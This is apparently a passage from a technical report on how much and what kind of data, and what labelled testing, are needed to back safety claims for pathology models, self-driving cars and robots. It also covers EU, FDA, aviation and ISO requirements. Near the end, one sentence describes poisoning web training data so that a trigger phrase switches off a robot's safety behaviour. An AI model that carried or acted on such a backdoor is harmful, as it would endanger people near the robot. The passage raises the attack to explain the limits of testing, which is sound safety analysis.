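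Grisi and colleagues measured 20 pathology models on slides from the Camelyon collection, which also supplied the tumour slides in WILDS 2.0. The median margin ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 and was positive for 13 models. But for every model, the hospital mattered more on some images. The share of images without a positive margin ranged from 9 percent for GenBio-PathFM to 99 percent for Hibou-L. A model's average score can therefore look safe even when a sizeable minority of patients are at risk.

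To see whether a low margin leads to errors, the team trained simple classifiers on the models' features. They gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training set until one predicted the other perfectly. Models with low margins lost more accuracy as the link strengthened. The ranking by margin closely matched the ranking by lost accuracy, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. The correlations were weaker, at 0.64 to 0.85, for hospitals absent from the training set, because those hospitals also differ in other ways.

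A specialist cancer centre may contribute mostly malignant slides, while a general hospital contributes mostly benign ones. A classifier trained on both can then do well by recognising which laboratory a slide came from, and testing it on more slides from the same two places would not reveal the problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pretraining doesn't correct this kind of dataset bias.

One comparison suggests that pretraining on medical images can even strengthen the signature. Grisi's team included a version of DINOv2 trained on general images rather than pathology slides. Its median margin of 0.05 was higher than that of 11 of the 20 pathology models, and its features identified the hospital less accurately than those of nearly all the pathology models. But it was also the worst at separating tumour from normal tissue. The models also differ in size and training method, so the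 comparison can't show that the training images caused the difference.

Researchers disagree about how much more data would help. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness in an early version of the PathoROB study. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) summarises the literature as showing that features encode the hospital and scanner more prominently than biology, regardless of scale. The positive margins of 13 models count against that claim. Scale seems to weaken the hospital's influence without removing it, but larger models often differ in other ways too. For example, some of the best performers also trained on text reports.

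Targeted repairs have helped more quickly. Kömen's team adjusted the images' colours and corrected the features for differences between hospitals, which reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training raised every tested model's score on the PathoROB index, which, unlike the earlier ratio, runs from 0 to 1. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.84, and the models tended to converge at about 0.9. The weakest models gained the most, so a developer may not need to start with the most robust one.

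The company Aignostics helped create PathoROB, and in January 2026 it used the benchmark to advertise the robustness of its own new model, Atlas 2. This commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, and the data and code are public. But once companies compete on a benchmark, a high score becomes weaker evidence of how well a model will work at hospitals outside the benchmark.

### A lung cancer model in a working hospital

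The evidence for pathology foundation models is mostly retrospective, as the review *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs* notes. Even large tests across many hospitals usually use stored slides. For example, *Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model* describes tests of a brain-tumour classifier on slides from seven countries. The classifier's top prediction was the correct subtype 68 percent of the time, and its top three predictions included the correct subtype 84 percent of the time.

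Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, ran a model called EAGLE on new patients as their samples arrived. EAGLE uses a slide of lung cancer to predict whether the tumour has a mutation in the gene EGFR. Patients with the mutation need different drugs. The standard rapid test uses up tissue that the laboratory may need for full genetic sequencing, so a prediction from the image could save some of it.

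The team fine-tuned an openly available foundation model on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, with genetic test results as labels. The model had an AUC of 0.847 on other slides from that centre and 0.870 overall on stored slides from elsewhere, so there was no average loss at new sites. However, the AUC was lower at the two European sites, at 0.808 in Munich and 0.772 at a Swedish hospital, than at Mount Sinai, also in New York, where it was 0.870 to 0.884 depending on the scanner. The European sets had fewer than 100 slides each, so those scores are imprecise.

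In the prospective trial, EAGLE ran silently, meaning doctors didn't use its predictions. It had an AUC of 0.890 on samples from the original tumour. This is stronger evidence than a retrospective test in that nobody could choose the patients or adjust the model after seeing the answers. But it is weaker in another way, because the trial took place at Memorial Sloan Kettering, which had supplied the training slides, so it tested EAGLE on new patients but not at a new hospital.

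Campanella's team would use the model to decide only the cases with very low or very high scores. The laboratory would skip the rapid test for those cases and run it as usual for the rest. In a simulation on earlier patients, this cut rapid testing by 25 to 43 percent, depending on the cutoffs, with about the same reliability as the current procedure. Full sequencing would still confirm the positive cases. The model can therefore be useful without being right about every slide, as long as its extreme scores are reliable.

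An independent group then tested EAGLE at hospitals it chose itself. In *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.83 for 1,759 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston and 0.81 for 339 patients in a European study. These results support the claim that the model works at new hospitals.

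The overall score for the Boston hospital did not show the model's weaker results in two subgroups. Among Asian patients, the AUC was 0.68, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.55 to 0.78. Because EGFR mutations were much more common in this group, Rakaee's team repeated the comparison with equal mutation rates. The AUC was then 0.67 for Asian patients and 0.83 for European patients, though the confidence intervals overlapped. On samples from the pleura, the lining around the lungs, the AUC was 0.66.

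Rakaee and colleagues also tried skipping tests. With their cutoffs, this avoided up to 57 percent of rapid tests, and 95 percent of the negative results were correct. But it found only 84 percent of the mutations, so it would miss about 69 of the 432 patients in Boston who had one. The 95 percent figure is higher mainly because three-quarters of the patients had no mutation.

The model may need more slides from Asian patients, but those alone might not be enough. DeepGEM, a second model in the study, was trained on Chinese patients, yet it scored 0.52 on the Asian patients in Boston, hardly better than guessing. Training data can match the target in ancestry and still differ in staining, scanning or the type of sample.

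DeepGEM used frozen features from a pretrained network, while EAGLE used a fine-tuned network. Rakaee and colleagues take EAGLE's better results as evidence for fine-tuning. In Kumar's experiments, however, frozen features did better on many large shifts, where full fine-tuning damaged the pretrained features. Comparing DeepGEM with EAGLE can't show which approach is better, because the two models also differ in their training slides, their pretraining and the hospitals that supplied the data.

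### Recordings from vehicle fleets

A fleet of cars records far more data than people can label. Its operator can pick out rare scenes, for instance by saving a clip whenever a car brakes hard or a safety driver takes over. These triggers tend to miss hazards that the car fails to detect.

Machines can also label much of the footage. A car has to identify a distant shape at once, but a program that processes the recording afterwards can use later frames. If the shape becomes recognisable as a cyclist three seconds later, the program can track it back and label it in the earlier frames. This gives the on-board model training examples that are too hard for it to label itself. The method doesn't help with objects that the offline program never recognises.

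In pretraining, a model sees a few seconds of recorded traffic and predicts where everyone will move next, and the rest of the recording provides the correct answer. Researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, used about 500,000 hours of driving to study such models. They reported in 2025 that the error fell as a power law of the computing power used in training, so each doubling of computing power cut the error by a similar percentage. That result concerns average error, which hardly depends on how well the model handles a scene that makes up one millionth of the driving.

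Stopped school buses are one such scene. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo after one of its cars in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses at least 19 times that school year.

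Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December. The district reported further passings after software updates, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

More pictures of school buses would solve the problem only if the cars were failing to recognise the bus or its signals. The Atlanta car stopped first and then drove around the bus, so it may instead have misjudged when it was allowed to proceed. In that case, the developers would need to add training examples that show correct behaviour throughout an encounter, or change a rule in the planning software. A regulator that counts how often cars pass buses before and after an update can measure only the combined effect of the changes.

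The same difficulty affects most claims about fleets. Between two software releases, a company may add data, enlarge the network, change the planning rules and move into new neighbourhoods. If crashes then become rarer, the new data may account for all of the improvement or none of it. To find out, the company would have to train the same system with and without the added data and test both versions on the same scenes. It can run that experiment privately, and it has more reason to publish a success than to report that an expensive collection effort changed nothing.

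### Teaching a model where to withhold its prediction

A self-driving car can still act safely in an unfamiliar scene if it can detect which parts of the image it has misclassified. Williams and colleagues give the example of a horse on a road. Their training labels had no class for horses, so the network had to misclassify the animal. If the network classified the horse as a stationary object, a car might drive on as if the horse would not move. But the network marked most of the horse as uncertain.

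It learned to do this from unlabelled driving images. The labelled images came from Cityscapes, and the unlabelled ones from London, the New Forest in southern England and the Scottish Highlands, which look progressively less like German city streets. The network describes each pixel with a list of features and compares it with a typical example of each class, called a prototype. A pixel counts as certain if its similarity to the nearest prototype exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. Each round of training goes like this:

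1. Make two versions of an unlabelled image by cropping it and changing its colours.
2. Segment both versions and find the pixels that get the same class in each. This agreement stands in for accuracy, which the team can't measure without labels.
3. Set $\gamma$ so that the share of certain pixels equals the share of pixels that agree. If 70 percent agree, the 70 percent most similar to a prototype count as certain.
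4. Train the network to make its predictions for the certain pixels agree more closely, and leave the uncertain ones alone.

The last step pulls the pixels classed as certain towards their prototypes and away from the uncertain pixels, which makes the next threshold more accurate. On its own, this step would also let the network place every pixel near the same few prototypes, which would give perfect agreement but useless predictions. The team therefore penalised bunching the features together and segmented the two versions in different ways.

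The team labelled more than 700 test images from the three places. Each score below is the chance that a random pixel the model got right has a higher certainty than a random pixel it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Place | Best existing method | New method without images from the place | New method with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.755 | 0.793 | 0.895 |
| New Forest | 0.774 | 0.771 | 0.880 |
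| Scottish Highlands | 0.735 | 0.669 | 0.859 |

The middle column gives results with Cityscapes images in place of the unlabelled British ones. The drop shows that the training method was not enough without the new images. For Scotland, training directly on the Scottish images gave 0.776, and training on the London images first raised this to 0.859. The shift from Cityscapes to the Highlands was probably too large to learn in one step.

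Average error doesn't fully capture the value of these gains, because it counts a mistake as equally bad whether the label is withheld or trusted. A standard network trained only on Cityscapes labelled 39 percent of the Scottish pixels correctly and 61 percent wrongly. At a setting that favours reliable labels over complete ones, the new method kept correct labels for 37 percent of the pixels. Its published score at that setting implies that it kept wrong labels for at most 10 percent, and it withheld the rest. The car would have nearly as many correct labels as before but would trust far fewer wrong ones.

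Withholding labels also makes the network less useful. On average, more than half of each Scottish image had no usable label, and a car can't drive through a scene that is mostly unlabelled. Up to 10 percent of pixels also had wrong labels that were trusted, which is far too many for a car to rely on this network alone. Williams's thesis uses detection to keep a robot inside its *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. Broader training enlarges that domain, and detection signals when the robot has left it.

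A developer can set the threshold without labels from the new place, because the value of $\gamma$ from training worked almost as well as one chosen with 20 labelled test images. The method also processes 183 images a second on one graphics chip, compared with at most 17 for an ensemble of ten networks.

The new method's advantage shrank when labelled images from BDD100K, which are more varied, replaced those from Cityscapes. In Scotland, the ten-network ensemble scored 0.866 and the new method 0.855, but the new method still led in London, by 0.889 to 0.834. Labelled images from a wide range of roads can therefore improve how well a model's mistakes can be detected, as well as its accuracy, even when none of the images come from the target domain.

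Agreement between a network's predictions on two versions of an image is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. Cropping and recolouring can reveal a prediction that depends on small details, but if the network makes the same mistake on both versions, the predictions still agree, and training can then make the network more confident in that mistake.

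## How much labelled test data a safety claim needs

Yan's team trained a network for bad weather with only 25 labelled Swiss images, but needed 406 labelled images to measure how well it worked. Unlabelled data can lower a model's error rate in a new domain, but showing that the rate has fallen requires known outcomes from that domain, such as annotators' labels, genetic test results or records of which cars crashed. This is because different target labels can fit the same unlabelled data, which also prevents developers from measuring λ and underlies the impossibility theorems.

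Extra labels from the original domain don't make up for missing labels from the new one. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) describes a test of a clothing classifier that also has to work on images rotated by 20 degrees. Under an assumed limit on the size of the shift, labels from both domains were enough to measure the classifier's errors with the required precision, but no number of labels from the original domain alone was enough.

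### The rule of three

Suppose a model has an error rate of $p$ and a developer tests it on $n$ independent cases. The chance that it gets all of them right is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

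$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model makes no errors on $n$ labelled test examples, the 95 percent upper limit on its true error rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than this limit, a perfect result would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who report operations without complications. A surgeon with 300 such operations can claim only, with 95 percent confidence, that the complication rate is below 1 percent.

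To support a claim that a model errs less than once in 10,000 cases, the model must get about 30,000 labelled cases right without a single error. At 3.3 hours and $66 per image, fully labelling 30,000 snowy street scenes would take 99,000 hours and cost about $2 million. A narrower claim can take much less time to test. If annotators only have to confirm whether a pedestrian is present, at ten seconds per image, the work takes 83 hours.

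The 30,000 cases are a minimum. If the model makes one error in the test, the upper limit rises to about $4.7/n$, and the same claim needs 47,000 cases. With two errors, it needs 63,000. A model that meets the standard can still fail the test. With a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, a model has only a 22 percent chance of making no errors in 30,000 cases, and even at 1 in 100,000 the chance is 74 percent. The developer can't reuse the same cases after correcting an error, because a model adjusted to those cases will do better on them than on new ones.

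### Separate conditions and repeated frames

A perfect score on 30,000 mixed cases bounds only the average error rate for that mix. Suppose the cases come equally from 50 conditions, such as fog at night or snow at a junction. A model that fails on 1 in 200 cases in one condition and never in the other 49 has an average error rate of only 1 in 10,000.

If the claim must hold in each condition separately, each condition needs its own 30,000 cases, or 1.5 million in total. There is still a 5 percent risk per condition of approving a model whose error rate is at the limit. If the model were at the limit in all 50 conditions, the chance of wrongly approving it in at least one would be 92 percent. Keeping this combined risk to 5 percent means allowing only 0.1 percent per condition, which changes the 3 in the formula to 6.9 and raises the total to about 3.5 million cases.

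Combining separate limits causes the opposite problem by making the limit for the mix too high. With 600 cases and no failures in each of the 50 conditions, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 200 for each condition, so the average of the 50 limits is also 1 in 200. The pooled cases support a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the mix. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism. A developer should therefore decide before testing whether the claim is about the mix or about every condition in it.

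The formula also requires independent cases, which consecutive video frames are not. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes. If a model recognises a pedestrian in one frame, it will almost certainly do so in the next, so the second frame adds very little evidence. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

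Here $m$ is the number of frames per clip, and $r$ is the correlation between the errors in two frames of the same clip. If the 30,000 frames come from 100 ten-second clips and $r$ is 0.9, they are equivalent to about 111 independent cases. The upper limit is then 2.7 percent instead of 0.01 percent. The developer cannot estimate $r$ from a test without errors, so the cautious choice is to count each clip once. Clips from the same street on the same day may also need to count as one case, and so may tissue patches from one patient.

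### Road miles

Some driving outcomes, such as crashes, can be recorded without annotators. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a self-driving fleet would need to drive to demonstrate its safety from such outcomes. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. The column headings below give the human rates per 100 million miles, and every row uses 95 percent confidence.

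| What the test must show | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20 percent, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

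The last row allows a 20 percent chance that the test misses a real improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the first mileage listed for deaths and about 500 years to cover the last. If the cars were only 5 percent safer than people, the test would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test-driving before release and also need other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies.

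Waymo's robotaxis have driven 271 million miles without a driver (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). The company says they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

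Such large differences over so many miles are strong evidence on injuries and crashes, provided the human drivers in the comparison drove on similar roads. The evidence on deaths is weaker because the total is still just short of the required 275 million miles, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The miles also accumulated after release, over many versions of the software and in the places where Waymo operates, so they are much weaker evidence about how the next version would drive in a snowy city.

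### Estimating accuracy without target labels

Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy in a new domain from unlabelled data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, which works like this:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled source images that it didn't train on. Suppose it is 90 percent.
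2. Find the confidence level that 90 percent of those images exceed. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. Count the unlabelled target images that exceed the same level. If 75 percent of the snow images do, the estimated accuracy on snow is 75 percent.

The estimates were typically within 6 points of the true accuracy, and within about one point for new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet. They were much worse when the target contained new kinds of object within familiar classes, such as dog breeds missing from the training data. On four such datasets, the average error ranged from about 7 to 18 points.

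Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every shift. The source labels and unlabelled target data, together with some assumption about the shift, determine the accuracy on the target data only if they also determine the correct target labels.

Suppose a classifier calls every wide figure a cyclist and every narrow one a pedestrian. In the source city, half the figures are cyclists, and 90 percent of cyclists and 30 percent of pedestrians look wide. The classifier is wrong 20 percent of the time, and 60 percent of all figures look wide. In the target city, 84 percent look wide, and the unlabelled images would be the same whether this is a covariate shift or a label shift. If it is a covariate shift, a wide figure is still a cyclist 75 percent of the time, and the error rate rises to 23 percent. If it is a label shift, 90 percent of the figures are now cyclists, and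 the error rate falls to 12 percent.

An estimate that is right on average can still be dangerous if it is often too optimistic. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore tried to find an upper limit on the error. They train a second, simpler classifier, called the critic, on the first network's features or outputs. The critic learns to agree with the network on source images and to disagree with it as often as possible on target images. If the critic manages to disagree often, a simple labelling exists that fits the source and would make the network wrong on many target images. The bound is

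$$R_T \;\le\; \hat R_S + (D_T - D_S) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}$$

Here $\hat R_S$ is the network's measured source error, and $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the shares of source and target images on which the critic disagrees with the network. The last term is a margin for sampling error, given $n_S$ labelled source examples and $n_T$ unlabelled target examples, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails because of sampling error. Suppose the source error is 5 percent and the critic disagrees on 2 percent of source images and 22 percent of target images. With 10,000 images from each domain and $\delta$ at 1 percent, the bound is 25 percent plus a margin of 3.4 percentage points.

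The bound assumes that the critic can find a labelling at least as unfavourable to the network as the true one. Rosenfeld and Garg tested this on 11 sets of vision benchmarks. A result counts as safe in the table if the predicted error was at least as high as the true error.

| Method | Safe results, ordinary features | Safe results, domain-adversarial features | Average gap from the true error, ordinary features |
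|---|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | 30% | 18% | 6.7 points |
| Critic trained on the network's outputs | 99% | 75% | 15.0 points |
| Critic trained on all the features | 100% | 100% | 28.1 points |

Domain-adversarial methods such as DANN suppress the differences between domains that the critic needs to disagree with the network on one domain but not the other. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure before they measured it. The same problem could occur in an ordinary network if a snow-covered sidewalk had features indistinguishable from those of a clear road. A critic that agrees with the network about roads would then have to agree about the sidewalk too.

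The critic can show a developer that a model may do badly in a new domain, but it can't support a claim about rare errors. Shrinking the margin to 1 in 10,000 would take about 1.15 billion examples from each domain, and the source examples would need labels.

### Choosing which cases to label

A developer who can afford some target labels can choose which cases to label from a large unlabelled pool, picking those that reveal the most about a fixed model's error rate. *Active Testing* (2021) calls this active testing. Picking the cases on which the model is least certain overstates its error rate, because those cases are harder than average. The developer has to correct for this by giving less weight to the kinds of case that the sample over-represents.

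A simple version divides the pool into groups. Suppose a model is unsure about 1,000 of 10,000 images, and the developer labels 100 random images from the unsure group and 100 from the rest. The model is wrong on 40 of the unsure images and 1 of the others. The raw error rate is 20.5 percent, but the unsure group is only a tenth of the pool, so the weighted estimate is $0.1 \times 0.40 + 0.9 \times 0.01$, or 4.9 percent. Sampling at random from the whole pool would take about 450 labels to be as precise. More elaborate versions use each result to pick the next case. As *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) notes, these methods usually consider only the cost of labelling and ignore the cost of computing.

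The saving mostly disappears when the errors that matter are rare and confident. A car that slows down whenever the model is unsure still relies on the model being right when it is confident. To show that confident mistakes affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 images overall, the developer would still need about 27,000 correct labels from the confident group.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to stretch target labels is to have a second model guess the outcomes of all the unlabelled cases and use the labelled ones to correct its guesses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the following estimate of an average:

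$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i) - Y_i\bigr)$$

The first term is the average guess $f$ over $N$ unlabelled cases. The second is the average amount by which the guesses exceed the true outcomes $Y$ on $n$ labelled cases. The 95 percent interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the guessing errors and $\sigma^2_f$ the variance of the guesses.

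Suppose a developer wants to know how often a car's detector misses pedestrians in snow. The fleet has recorded 101,000 separate encounters, and people check a random 1,000 of them for misses. A large offline model, too slow to run in the car, predicts whether the detector missed the pedestrian in each of the 101,000.

- On the 100,000 unchecked encounters, the offline model reports a miss in 4 percent.
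- On the 1,000 checked ones, people find 50 misses. The offline model finds 35 of these, overlooks 15 and reports 3 that didn't happen.
- Its guesses are therefore too low by $(15 - 3)/1{,}000$, or 1.2 points, and the corrected estimate is 5.2 percent.
- The variance of the guessing errors is about 0.0179 and that of the guesses 0.0384, which gives a 95 percent interval of 5.2 ± 0.8 percent.

The human labels alone give 5.0 ± 1.4 percent. Matching the narrower interval without the offline model's guesses would take about 2,600 labels, roughly 1,600 more than with them. In six scientific applications, Angelopoulos and colleagues reduced the number of labels needed to reach a conclusion by 15 to 60 percent. One question about proteins took 316 labels instead of 799, and one about gene expression took 764 instead of 900.

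Poor guesses can make the interval wider than one based on labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing how much weight to give the guesses. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the tuned version to the evaluation of AI outputs:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{w}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - w f(X_i)\bigr)$$

Setting $w$ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the guesses. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning the number of labels, which reduce to the ordinary formulas when the guesses carry no information. The gains in practice are often small, according to *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), partly because a model can be accurate on most inputs and fail systematically on others.

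The rule of three still applies to this method. Suppose the offline model reports no misses and people find none in $n$ checked encounters. The formula then gives an interval of zero width, which is wrong because its approximation fails when there are no errors to measure. The offline model could still be overlooking misses at a rate of up to $3/n$, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 human checks, however many encounters the offline model reviews.

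### When the right label changes

A concept shift, such as a change in the rules on whether gravel counts as road, leaves the images looking familiar, so the confidence method predicts high accuracy. The critic was trained to match the network's predictions on gravel in the source, so it also matches them in the target, and the bound stays low. Reweighting source examples to resemble the target also fails, because the examples keep their old labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged.

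Active testing and prediction-powered inference still work when the labelling rules change, because annotators label the target images by the target's rules. The offline model's predictions may follow the old rules, but the checked cases correct for that, although the interval is wider. Both methods need every case in the target pool to have a known chance of selection, and the basic form of prediction-powered inference needs the checked cases to be a random sample of that pool. Labels from before a rule change or from a different region would give the wrong correction.

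### What a foundation model has covered

A test supports a claim only for inputs like those in the test, so developers also want to know which conditions the training data covered. They can count the images of each condition in a labelled driving dataset, such as the few foggy ones in BDD100K, but an equivalent count for a foundation model's training data may be impractical or impossible.

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that broad coverage of the physical world, including failures and rare or dangerous events, matters more than the volume of data. They also point out that roboticists often can't fully inspect the training data for the pretrained models they build on. Developers therefore can't say how often, if ever, a robot's vision model has seen a toddler reaching for a hot pan.

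Access to the data would only partly solve this. Suppose a developer could inspect 10,000 random images from the 1.689 billion Instagram images selected for DINOv3, and none showed a wheelchair user on an icy road. By the rule of three, the full collection could still contain anywhere from no such images to about 500,000, or 0.03 percent of the total. A targeted search would narrow the range, but only for hazards that someone has thought of.

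Finding a domain's images in the pretraining data wouldn't show that the model had learned from them. Kempf's models trained on doodles but failed on doodles of classes they had seen only in other styles. Coverage in the pretraining data is a reason to expect good results in a domain, but labelled tests in that domain are still needed to confirm them.

Unknown pretraining data can also make test results misleading. If the test images, or near-duplicates of them, were on the web when the model's makers collected their data, a good score may partly reflect memorization. Mayilvahanan's team could search LAION-400M for near-duplicates because that dataset is public, but outsiders can't search an undisclosed collection. The safest test images are new recordings that the developer has never published.

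Even a large, fresh test set would miss some failures. Sinha and colleagues describe how an attacker could plant text in web data so that a harmless-looking phrase, such as "for testing only", later switches off a robot's safety behaviour. If the phrase never occurs in the test, 30,000 perfect results are no evidence of how the robot will behave when someone says it.

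## What laws and safety standards require of training data

The main rules and standards for medical devices, aircraft and cars call for evidence that the data suit the place where the system will work, but they do not specify how many images a developer must label. In December 2026, most of them were drafts, voluntary standards or laws that did not yet apply.

### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers the data behind "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online copy of the amended text, contains these duties:

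- Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
- The data must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system.
- Developers must manage how they collect, label and clean the data, and must record where the data came from.
- They must identify gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to fill them.

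Recital 67, an explanatory note in the Act, applies the quality requirement to labels too. Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". It lets developers meet the criteria with a combination of datasets, so a large foreign dataset and a small local one could presumably meet them together.

None of this applies yet, because in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the general start date of 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers explained that delays to technical standards and national oversight bodies had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

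Cars and aircraft are on a separate list, and the Act does not apply to them directly for most purposes. The European Union plans to add matching requirements to its vehicle and aviation laws. The 2026 law also moved machinery to the separate list, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Article 10 would probably cover a cancer test like EAGLE if a company sold it in Europe, but not a car's system for finding snowy sidewalks.

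### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes into much more detail, but only in a non-binding draft. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what a company should submit when it wants to sell an AI device. The agency has made finalising the draft a top priority for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

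The draft recommends describing the patients, the range of disease, the scanners and the clinical sites in both the training and the test data. Test data should generally come from sites that supplied no development data. A single site is generally not enough, and at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Companies should also report results for subgroups, because a good overall score can hide a poor score for one subgroup, as EAGLE's overall score did for Asian patients in Boston.

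Under the draft, a company should describe the expertise of the annotators who labelled its data, the instructions they received, how it settled disagreements and how it will handle wrong labels. The FDA recommends that annotators work without seeing each other's decisions. Where clinicians' judgements serve as the correct answers, the company should also report how much those judgements vary.

### Aircraft and road vehicles

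The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published machine-learning guidance in 2024 and followed it with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA designed the proposal to address the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It sets out a general framework, which EASA planned to apply to the separate branches of aviation in a second proposal in 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

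In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA expects a company to show that its system works safely within a declared operational domain. The evidence includes controls on how the company collects, selects and labels data and on whether the data are representative, as well as robustness tests and performance monitoring.

Carmakers use voluntary standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). One of them, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a neural network misclassifies a snowy sidewalk as road. It sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to reduce the hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable. New data can help by revealing hazardous scenarios and by training the system to handle them.

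ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this thinking to AI components. Under it, developers write safety requirements for a dataset, design and build it, check it against the requirements and maintain it, much as they would for a physical part. Missing conditions and wrong labels count as shortcomings in the dataset. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO must later confirm, replace or withdraw.

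### Turning the operational design domain into a checklist

Developers can check whether training data are "broad" only by comparing them with a list of conditions, which the operational design domain supplies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how developers set the domain's limits at the start of a project, for example on rain and wind speed. A developer can then divide each attribute into ranges, set a minimum number of examples for each combination of ranges, and count the examples in the data.

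Suppose a car is meant to drive in three kinds of weather, by day and by night, and the developer wants at least 200 labelled images of each combination. All the numbers in the table, including the minimum, are invented.

| Condition | Labelled images | Further unlabelled images | Labels still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, day | 2,400 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Clear, night | 310 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Rain, day | 220 | 6,000 | 0 |
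| Rain, night | 60 | 2,500 | 140 |
| Snow, day | 90 | 3,000 | 110 |
| Snow, night | 0 | 40 | 200 |

The 3,080 labelled images average more than 500 per condition, but half the conditions have fewer than 500. Filling the gaps requires 450 more labels, which would take about 1,485 hours and cost about $29,700 at the earlier rates for bad-weather scenes. Annotators can label images the company already has for rainy nights and snowy days, but someone has to record at least 160 more images of snowy nights.

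The developer could also remove snowy nights from the operational design domain. This avoids labelling data from those nights, but the car must then detect snow at night and not drive in it.

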